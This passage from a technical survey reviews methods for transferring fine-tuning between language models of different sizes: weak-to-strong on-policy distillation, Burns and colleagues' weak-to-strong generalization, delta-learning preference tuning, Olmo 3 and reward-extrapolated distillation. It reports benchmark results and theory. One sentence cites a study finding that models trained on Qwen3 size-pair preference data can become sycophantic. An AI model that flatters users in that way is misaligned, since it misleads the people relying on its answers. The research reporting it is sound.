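Scoring with three frozen models instead of one increased the time per training step by 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds. The increase is small because generating the student's text takes most of the time. A full run of 100 steps would take about 29 hours on two B200 processors.

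### Three kinds of contrast

Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the student and tried three pairs based on smaller models. The first was Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. The second was Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, which differed in size rather than tuning. The third was Qwen3-4B with a correct hint in its prompt and with a wrong one. The maths scores are averages over four sets of competition problems, and the code scores are averages over three tests.

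| Contrast | Better small model, maths | Student after, maths | Better small model, code | Student after, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 51.8 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 | 23.0 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Right and wrong hints | 14.9 (no hint) | 18.4 | 54.8 (no hint) | 58.7 |

The student scored 17.0 on maths and 57.6 on code before training. With the first contrast, it ended 3 points above the 4B expert on maths but slightly below it on code. Plain imitation of the expert gave 46.5 on maths and 58.7 on code.

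Plain imitation did no harm here because the 4B expert, though smaller than the student, was better at maths. It outscored the student by 31.8 points before any transfer, so running the expert alone would have provided most of the student's 34.8-point gain.

The untrained models that Yu and colleagues call base models are Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode, which writes out long reasoning before an answer, switched off. Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 in this setting but started at 72.5% in Feng and colleagues' experiments, presumably with thinking on and room for longer answers. That is higher than the 68.9% the 8B student reached after W2S-OPD, so much of the student's rise from 17.0% may come from bringing back long reasoning it already had in its other mode. This still transfers behaviour, but it is easier than teaching a new ability.

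The contrast by size is more surprising, because both small models were worse than the student and neither needed further training. It added 6.0 points on maths and 1.2 on code. Almost half of the maths gain came from one of the four tests, where the student went from 9.0% to 20.1%. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one, which made the pair more alike, reduced the maths average from 23.0 to 21.7. This method applies the idea of contrastive decoding to training. Its success suggests that the student can benefit from the difference between a worse model and a better one, even when that difference isn't a fine-tuning shift.

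Hints added only 1.4 and 1.1 points, and they require reference solutions, so the supervision doesn't come only from weak models. Neither of these two comparisons includes a plain-imitation run.

Yu and colleagues took the 1% of tokens in the student's solutions that each pair raised most and sorted them by stage of problem-solving, which gives some idea of what each contrast promotes. Planning accounted for 8.6% of all tokens, but 15.7% of those raised by the reinforcement learning pair and 12.6% of those raised by the size pair. The size pair put more weight on analysing the problem and carrying out the steps. The right-and-wrong-hint pair favoured the final answer, as expected when the hint contains it.

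The student was also tested on GPQA Diamond and on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, to see whether training on maths had damaged other abilities. With W2S-OPD, the student's GPQA score rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, compared with 54.4% with plain imitation and 51.8% for the expert. Its IFBench score rose from 26.3% to 27.0% with W2S-OPD and fell to 25.9% with plain imitation. These IFBench differences are too small to show that one method preserves general ability and the other erodes it, but W2S-OPD did no visible damage.

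A student can also learn from several pairs at once. Yu and colleagues mixed maths and code problems and used the matching expert for each. The resulting model averaged 52.1 on maths and 61.1 on code, about the same as two models trained separately. Adding the shifts together instead would give the same result in any order, whereas training on them one after another might overwrite what the student learned first.

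### Larger students and missing comparisons

In *Waypoint-OPD*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Alibaba Cloud, repeated Direct-OPD with larger students. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, separately for maths and for code, and transferred the shifts to three Qwen3 models. They also left thinking mode off when training the teachers. The maths teacher's average score over seven tests rose from 24.8 to 56.1, and the code teacher's average over five tests rose from 37.6 to 55.4.

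| Student | Maths, start | Maths, plain imitation | Maths, Direct-OPD | Code, start | Code, plain imitation | Code, Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 |

Direct-OPD beat plain imitation in all six cases, by 1.4 to 6.7 points. This is good evidence for subtracting the earlier model, because it comes from researchers who did not help design the method and covers code as well as maths.

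On maths, the students gained 28 to 30 points, nearly as much as the teacher's 31. On code, where they started closer to the teacher's final level, they gained between a third and just over half as much as the teacher's 18-point gain. Most students ended within a few points of the teacher, and the 8B student stayed below it on both subjects. Larger students did not reliably gain more from the same shift.

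Hou and colleagues don't report reinforcement learning on the students themselves, and Yu and colleagues don't report it for their 8B model. We therefore can't calculate how much of the benefit of direct tuning these transfers recovered. An 8B model trained like the 4B expert might score about 51.8, or it might score well above that, in which case W2S-OPD would look like a way to save compute by accepting a lower score.

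The composite's accuracy when it generates text itself is also missing. The student is trained to reproduce the composite, so comparing their accuracies would show whether training loses part of the benefit or adds to it by using text the student generates. Feng and colleagues don't report the composite's accuracy for their models either.

The size ratios are also modest. The 8B student is twice the size of its teacher, the 14B student three and a half times, and R1-Distill-7B less than five times. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs less computation per token than the 4B teacher. Proxy-tuning and ThinkLogit worked across ratios of 10 and 21, though they recovered less. It is not yet known whether a shift from a 4B model can train a model with hundreds of billions of weights, where the savings would be greatest.

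### When the shift is unreliable

The shift, like the ratios that Mitchell and colleagues tried to truncate, can be large for a token that has a very low probability under both small models. That token may be plausible under the student model, which has learned things the small models haven't or has a different style.

Such an error affects one answer during generation, but it can compound during training because the student learns to produce whatever earns a high reward, including text that the small pair scores inaccurately. Feng and colleagues name this as the main limitation of Direct-OPD, and it is why the KL penalty matters. If the penalty is too weak, the student drifts into text to which both small models assign low probability, where the difference between them is mostly noise, but too strong a penalty prevents the student from following the shift at all.

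Long solutions cause the same problem, because the student's text can drift further from anything the small models would have written with each added token. Feng and colleagues trained a student for 40 steps with solutions cut off at 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. The 6,000-token setting had the lowest AIME accuracy, at 45.6% compared with 48.8% for 2,000 tokens. Yet it earned the most reward, meaning that it had moved furthest in the direction of the shift as measured by the small pair. Accuracy probably fell because the extra reward came from late passages that the small models scored inaccurately.

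Training on only the first 2,000 tokens of solutions moved the large model towards the small model's shift throughout solutions of about 16,000 tokens. Habits such as checking a step seem to carry over to later parts of a solution without separate training there.

W2S-OPD let its student write up to 16,384 tokens and still did well, which seems to conflict with this result. One difference is that all its models came from the Qwen3 family and worked in the same mode, so the student's long solutions may have been less unusual for the small pair. The two papers also differ in their candidates, their strengths and many other ways, and no experiment varies only the length in both setups.

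Plain imitation gives a more extreme example of a teacher misjudging a student's text. Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pre-trained. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% reached the limit and none were severely repetitive.

The cause of the collapse was visible before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's score, the top group contained the longest and most repetitive ones. A sentence is easy to predict once it has been repeated a few times, so the teacher gives each further copy a good score even though it would never have started the loop. Removing answers that hit the length limit from the training signal raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. A student that had already gone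 through supervised tuning did not collapse and reached 16.4%.

Subtracting an earlier version of the teacher should remove some of this bias, because both versions assign the repetition high probability. Nobody has tested that directly, and Cui and colleagues studied only small models on mathematics. Still, their result shows that a teacher can write well and yet judge a student's writing poorly.

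Hou and colleagues look for unreliable shifts by examining how the small model changed during training. They save an extra version halfway through, at step 600 of 1,200, and split the shift into an early and a late part. A total shift of +1 for a token may consist of +0.5 and +0.5, or of +2 followed by −1. Direct-OPD treats the two cases alike, but in the second case the shift overshot and then partly reversed, which might mean that the change was partly accidental.

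At each position, their method subtracts the average change across the student's top 16 tokens, so that only relative preferences count, and then computes the cosine of the angle between the two parts. The cosine is 1 when the parts point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The method multiplies the whole shift by the cosine if it is positive and ignores the position otherwise.

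This requires one more small model to score the text, but no new training of the teacher. It raised the average by 1.2 to 2.7 points over Direct-OPD in all six settings. With the 8B student on maths, removing the weights or shuffling them between positions lowered the score, so the benefit depended on each weight's position. The method can still keep a bad shift, since a small model may move steadily in a direction that is wrong for a larger one.

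## Training a large model on weaker models' labels and answers

Measuring a fine-tuning shift requires two versions of a small model and their probabilities for every token. A large model can also learn from weaker models' answers alone. A developer can treat a weak model's answers as correct and train the large model to reproduce them, or pair them with answers from a still weaker model and train the large model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

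### A weak supervisor and a strong student

This line of work takes its name from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models existed to test, so they used a small model in place of the person. Their models were pre-trained versions of GPT-4 at many sizes, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

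Each experiment compares three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with mistakes.
2. The strong student is a large base model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large base model fine-tuned on correct labels.

The measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

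If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero. Mitchell and colleagues used this same stricter scale for emulated fine-tuning. Theorists also use PGR, for instance in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026).

The labels define the task for the large model, but they also contain the small model's errors. This training doesn't subtract the small model's behavior before tuning, so the large model has to overcome those errors using what it has already learned.

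### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | a loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles, predicting the best move | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | a chain of intermediate models |
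| Reward modelling, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on the text of the conversations |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain for chess, in which each model trained on labels from the next smaller one. This improved chess results most for the largest students, but the same method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

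Reward modelling is the task closest to ordinary preference tuning, so its low PGR matters most to a developer who hopes to replace human judgments with a small model's. First training the student on the conversations without the preference labels raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. Some replies in those conversations came from people or stronger models, so this step may have given the student help beyond the small model's labels.

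### How a student can beat its labels

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of film reviews at random. No rule about the text predicts the mistakes, so the correct rule fits the labels best, and a student that learns it will be right every time while agreeing with only 70% of the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor instead takes every sarcastic review literally, its mistakes follow a rule, and a student with enough examples can learn to repeat them.

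Real supervisors' mistakes are at least partly of the second sort. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. They also got worse when they trained too long. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model may have difficulty fitting another's mistakes from limited data.

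The student also starts with a good deal of knowledge. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. The supervisor's labels therefore mostly had to indicate which task to do.

Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student model's internal activations. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the base model's activations and 78% after the model had trained on a weaker model's labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct distinction easier to read from the student's activations.

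### The confidence loss

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from a label. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own prediction, even when the label disagrees. Suppose the supervisor labels a sarcastic review "positive" but the student gives "negative" a higher probability. The label term then pushes the student towards "positive", while the added term pushes it further towards "negative".

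With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting PGR, about half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization* places the resulting model's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly on examples that the supervisor had got wrong, which is what the term was meant to achieve. But the term reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are right. It made small students slightly worse and failed on some tasks. It is a good choice when the student is much more capable in the subject than the supervisor, but a developer without correct labels can't easily check whether that is the case.

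Burns and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well large models would learn from human supervision. Large models learn from human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more readily than a small model's mistakes. The models' pre-training text also probably contained material like the test questions, which makes the relevant knowledge easier to bring out.

### Theories of when the student wins

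Several theories connect the student's gain to its failure to fit the labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) traces this idea to 2024 work on regression with squared error, which related the gain to the "misfit", the distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's.

For example, suppose the supervisor's predictions miss the truth by 3 in a direction the student can reproduce and by 4 in a direction it can't. The supervisor's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student fits the labels as closely as it can, so it copies only the first error, and its squared error is 9. The gain of 16 equals the squared misfit between the student's predictions and the labels. A student able to reproduce both errors would fit the labels perfectly and gain nothing.

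*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to differences between output distributions, and proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The older proofs also required the student's possible functions to form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also possible. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Their analysis suggests that larger students and more confident predictions help, and in their experiments, adding a reversed form of the cross-entropy loss consistently improved the student.

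More weak labels can help or hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes this in linear regression. In one regime, the student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels lies between two limits. In another, the student has to exceed a certain width, and then more labels help. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a simple kind of neural network and finds that stopping training early helps, because the student first learns the parts of the teacher's function that matter for the task. This fits the overtraining that Burns and colleagues saw. However, both theories concern much simpler models, and developers can't yet use them to decide when to stop training a language model.

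### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

Preference tuning uses weak answers in pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning to prefer one answer to the other, even when it could write a better answer than either. On this view, the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, or delta.

Their simplest test defines quality as the number of section headings in bold. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 of them per answer.

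| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards using three headings. Preference tuning taught it that more headings were better, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. This happened because comparisons give a direction but no stopping point. A student trained on them can therefore surpass both of its sources, but it can also go much too far, whereas a student that fits its supervisor's labels more and more closely ends up as a copy of the supervisor.

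The effects were smaller with real answers. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas using DPO to train it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones raised the average to 64.5.

### Replacing a GPT-4o judge with two small models

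The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. In the original recipe, the next stage was preference tuning on 271,000 prompts, with answers from models of up to 72B parameters and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated answers with only two small models from one family, and always treated the larger model's answer as better.

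The student's average over eleven tests was 57.2 before this training. The last column divides each gain by the gain from the original data.

| Preference data | Preferred model's own average | Student afterwards | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 36% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 107% |
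| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 100% |

The best result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because the quality of the preferred answers, rather than the deltas, could explain much of the gain. Qwen 2.5 3B, the preferred model, was level with the student on average but far ahead in mathematics, scoring 63.1% against 31.2% on MATH. About 85% of the student's total gain came from the seven tests on which Qwen was already ahead. Answer quality can't explain all of the gain, because on AlpacaEval 2 the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1, twice Qwen's score.

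The pair with the smallest gain is a cleaner test because Qwen 2.5 1.5B was worse than the student on nine of the eleven tests. The student improved on eight of those nine. On arithmetic word problems, the two small models scored 66.2% and 39.2%, while the student's score rose from 76.0% to 79.8%.

Geng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check the rule that the larger model's answer is better. GPT-4o chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's choices gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model's answer. With another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, training on answers from the 3B and 1.5B models raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as training on that student's original preference data.

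### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues varied the delta by making a dataset from every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same pattern, which may be why much weaker data could match it.

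Only two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both trained it to prefer the 72B model's answers, in one case over the 14B model's and in the other over the 32B model's. This training made the student less likely to give either the preferred or the rejected answers, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it did harm by steering the student away from rejected answers that were better than its own.

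The quality of the preferred answer mattered less. Once the model that wrote it was about as good as the student, using a better model added little. Training on the best preference dataset with answers from a 3B model even worked better than imitating the 72B model's answers. That comparison somewhat favors preference tuning, since the student had already imitated answers by people and GPT-4o and may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

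### Two teachers in logistic regression

Geng and colleagues prove, in a much simpler setting, that deltas can work. Each model is a vector in $d$ dimensions, and it labels an input 1 if the input is less than 90° from the vector and 0 otherwise. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the vector that gives the correct labels, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

The student trains to give more probability to the better teacher's label and less to the worse teacher's. Write $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ for the two teachers. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

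$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher is closer to the truth, so this difference always points partly towards it. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. If $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the student's and teachers' angles to the true arrow, a little training helps when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

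The overlap measures how closely the difference between the two teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. When there are many dimensions, errors in random directions hardly overlap. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

However, the improvement can be tiny. If none of the errors overlap, the student in this example peaks at 80.2% and then declines, approaching 57% if training continues indefinitely. A student trained only on the better teacher's labels would peak higher, at 81.8%, before falling to the teacher's 70%. The theorem therefore shows that a student can learn from differences alone, but not that differences work better than labels.

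Training on the difference between two teachers has a clear advantage when the models make the same kind of error. For example, suppose all the arrows lie in one plane, on the same side of the truth, with the student at 36°, the better teacher at 54° and the worse one at 72°. Training on the better teacher's labels turns the student away from the truth from the first step. The difference between the teachers points to 27° on the other side of the truth, so training on it turns the student towards the truth. Even if the student passes the truth and turns all the way to the difference, it ends at 85% accuracy. Language models learn from similar text and plausibly share many errors, and subtraction removes part of what they share, as it does in emulated fine-tuning.

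### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used delta learning in its next family of open models. For the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, both in thinking mode. This stage used about 200,000 prompts.

The preferred solutions therefore came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, which is larger than the 7B version of Olmo 3 and the same size as the 32B version. Further supervised tuning on these solutions made Olmo worse, and there were too few open reasoning models to supply a varied pool for a judge to rank. The solutions became useful again when the developers paired them with much worse ones.

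| Olmo 3 Think 7B | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 |

The average over all 17 measures in the report rose by about 2 points, with eleven scores rising and six falling. Ettinger and colleagues also found that they had to stop preference tuning early to get good results, as one would expect if comparisons indicate which way to change a model but not how far.

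For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the Olmo team used the same two Qwen models with thinking switched off. They also added pairs ranked by a GPT judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. The 32B version's AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 in this stage, but because the data was mixed, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the size-based pairs.

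### When the difference is mostly style

A large and a small model differ in more than quality, and the student can learn any difference that is consistent. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily this can happen. If the preferred model has some habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model has it in a share $p_r$, then looking only at the habit identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

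$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A student that looks only for bullet points will be right 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because bullet points are just as frequent in the new pairs.

Curci and colleagues took a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. The first six students, from 1.5B to 8B parameters, all improved on average when trained on the original data. When trained on the pair's answers, three got worse and the others stayed level or gained much less. A seventh student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, gained 4.8 points from the original data but lost an average of 0.1 points across several single pairs of models.

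The students learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones far more reliably than with the original data, but this didn't make them better at the tests. In the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B data, the preferred answer was the longer one 82% of the time. Length can't fully explain the poor results, since pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such bias and also gave poor results. On arithmetic problems, a classifier that used only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, separated one pair's answers fairly well and another's perfectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained on Qwen3 size pairs, including the 32B and 0.6B pair, can also become sycophantic.

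These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data with two different students. The prompts, students and model pairs all differ, and no experiment changes them one at a time. Both groups used students of at most 8B parameters. Without a judge, increasing the number of models writing the answers to nine raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B, but not for Mistral 7B, and judged data still did much better.

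Model size is also a less reliable guide to answer quality on reasoning tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used known answers to test whether the larger model's answer was the better of two. When exactly one answer was correct, it came from the larger model in 85% to 89% of pairs on agent tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. In most pairs, both answers were wrong. With one pair of search models, training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B model's answers over the 3B model's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

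The student may not need correct answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used pairs of mathematical solutions by a 4B Nemotron model to train an 8B one, which scored about 71.1% beforehand. Every combination of right and wrong answers raised the score to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including pairs in which both answers were wrong and pairs in which a wrong answer was labelled as better than a right one. The gain in the last case is hard to explain as learning from better answers. Either the wrong solutions were better in some other way, or part of the gain came simply from training on mathematics.

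## Transfer from large models to small ones

Developers more often transfer tuning from a large model to a small one, because large models are expensive to run and don't fit on many devices. Down-scaling still requires running the large models, so developers usually use distillation instead, which trains a smaller model to behave like a large one.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training the student on text the teacher has generated as the most common method. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation has also become a standard stage of fine-tuning. Copying all of a larger teacher's behaviour is usually desirable, but a small student may be unable to reproduce it.

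### Distillation as reward maximisation

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a special case of the KL-penalised problem behind emulated fine-tuning. Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the student, and take any third model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a reference. Then

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

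Imitating the teacher is the same as maximising an implicit reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Any reference model gives the same result, because it appears in both the reward and the penalty and cancels out.

The reference starts to matter when the reward has a weight $\lambda$ other than 1. The best student is then

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_T(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

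A weight between 0 and 1 puts the student between the reference and the teacher. A weight above 1 moves it past the teacher, along the direction from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD.

The first test used a single model size. The teacher was Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on maths, with thinking mode off, and the student was the same model before that training. On four sets of competition problems, the student started at 15.4% and the teacher scored 46.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation brought the student to 46.5%, and $\lambda = 1.25$ brought it to 48.0%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 could make training unstable, probably because it favoured tokens with misleadingly large ratios.

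Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%, so a little more training alone doesn't explain the student's higher score. However, when the teacher had trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500, the extrapolated student beat it by only 0.3 points on maths. On code, the student led the 500-step teacher by 0.9 points and the 1,200-step teacher by 1.2.

### Reward correction

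By default, the reference is the student's starting version. If the teacher is larger, the ratio then combines the effect of tuning with every other difference between a large model and a small one. Yang and colleagues expect these other differences to add noise. Their "reward correction" instead uses the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference, so the ratio measures how that training changed the teacher.

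The invented numbers for Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace show the difference, with $\lambda = 1.25$:

| Answer | Large tuned teacher | Goal without correction | Goal with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Wrong city | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| A year | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both versions make the year less likely. Without the correction, the odds of the right city against the wrong one also rise from 3:1 to about 4.4:1, because the small base model gave the wrong city a higher probability. With the correction, the odds stay at 3:1 because tuning did not change them. The uncorrected version happens to give a better result here, but it would also exaggerate any difference in phrasing between large and small models.

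Reward correction is the large-to-small counterpart of Direct-OPD, which rewards a large student with a small pair's shift. Direct-OPD's target is the student's own starting model plus the shift, whereas reward correction's target is the whole tuned teacher plus an extra quarter of the shift, and doesn't include the student's starting model. In both methods, the larger model supplies most of the target distribution.

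### Results with a 30B teacher

In their main test across model sizes, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 to teach two smaller Qwen3 models, again with the students' thinking mode off. The scores are averages over the same four sets of maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning used as many teacher-written solutions per problem as the students wrote in the on-policy runs.

| Training | 1.7B student | 4B student |
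|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Supervised tuning on the teacher's solutions | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Reward extrapolation, without correction | 25.4 | 45.3 |
| Teacher's own score | 59.7 | 59.7 |

Extrapolation improved on standard distillation by 2.3 and 2.7 points, with gains on all four tests for both students. Training on the student's own text instead of the teacher's made a bigger difference, especially for the 1.7B model.

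Yang and colleagues did not test reward correction with this teacher because they couldn't get the version from before its reinforcement learning. They tested the correction only with their own 4B teachers and the 1.7B student, and report that it consistently improved extrapolation on maths and code. Its benefit with a much larger teacher is unknown, and it would require running a second large model to score the student's text.

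In the paper's other experiments, tuning the 4B model directly with reinforcement learning on the same maths problems reached 46.0% after 500 steps and 51.9% after 1,200. Extrapolation from the 30B teacher closed 98% of the gap to the shorter run and 82% of the gap to the longer one. Extrapolation also used fewer solutions written by the student (about 102,000, compared with 512,000 in the shorter run), but it required the 30B model to score them.

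The 4B teacher from the single-size test produced a better 4B student than the 30B teacher did, even though its own score was almost 14 points lower. Its student reached 46.5% with standard distillation and 48.0% with extrapolation, compared with 42.6% and 45.3% for the 30B teacher's student, and training took 50 steps instead of 100. The 4B teacher had been trained from the student's own weights, so it probably wrote and scored solutions in a way that was easier for the student to follow.

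Something besides size also limited the students' scores. The 1.7B model reached 37.3% on AIME 2024 after extrapolation, but the same model started at 48.3% in Feng and colleagues' experiments, presumably with thinking mode on.

### Extrapolation on other models

Li, Chen and colleagues tried extrapolation with $\lambda = 1.25$ on four pairs in which the student was an earlier version of the teacher. In all four, the student finished 5 to 17 points below its teacher. With Qwen3-4B, the student ended 14 points below its own starting score.

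They blame noise in the training signal. The usual procedure estimates the ratio from one sampled token at each position, and the noise in the extra term remains even when the student is already close to the teacher. If tuning changed the teacher only a little, the extra term may contain more noise than useful signal. In the Qwen3-4B pair, reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's score by only 2.8 points, compared with about 30 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

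The length of training may matter too. Li, Chen and colleagues trained for 500 steps, ten times as long as Yang and colleagues did at a single size. When they varied $\lambda$ on one of the pairs, the run at 1.25 peaked by step 150 and then declined. Extrapolation therefore seems safest with a large shift and a short run, though the models in this test were the same size. Their alternative, which extrapolates the model's internal activations, requires a teacher and student with the same architecture, so in its present form it can't transfer from a large model to a small one.

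### Small students and strong reasoners

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for the point where a stronger teacher stops helping. They trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set, changing only which model wrote the solutions. One comparison was between long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview and short reasoning from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between solutions from 72B and 3B Qwen2.5 teachers. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests for the Qwen2.5 students, except the 14B one.

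| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

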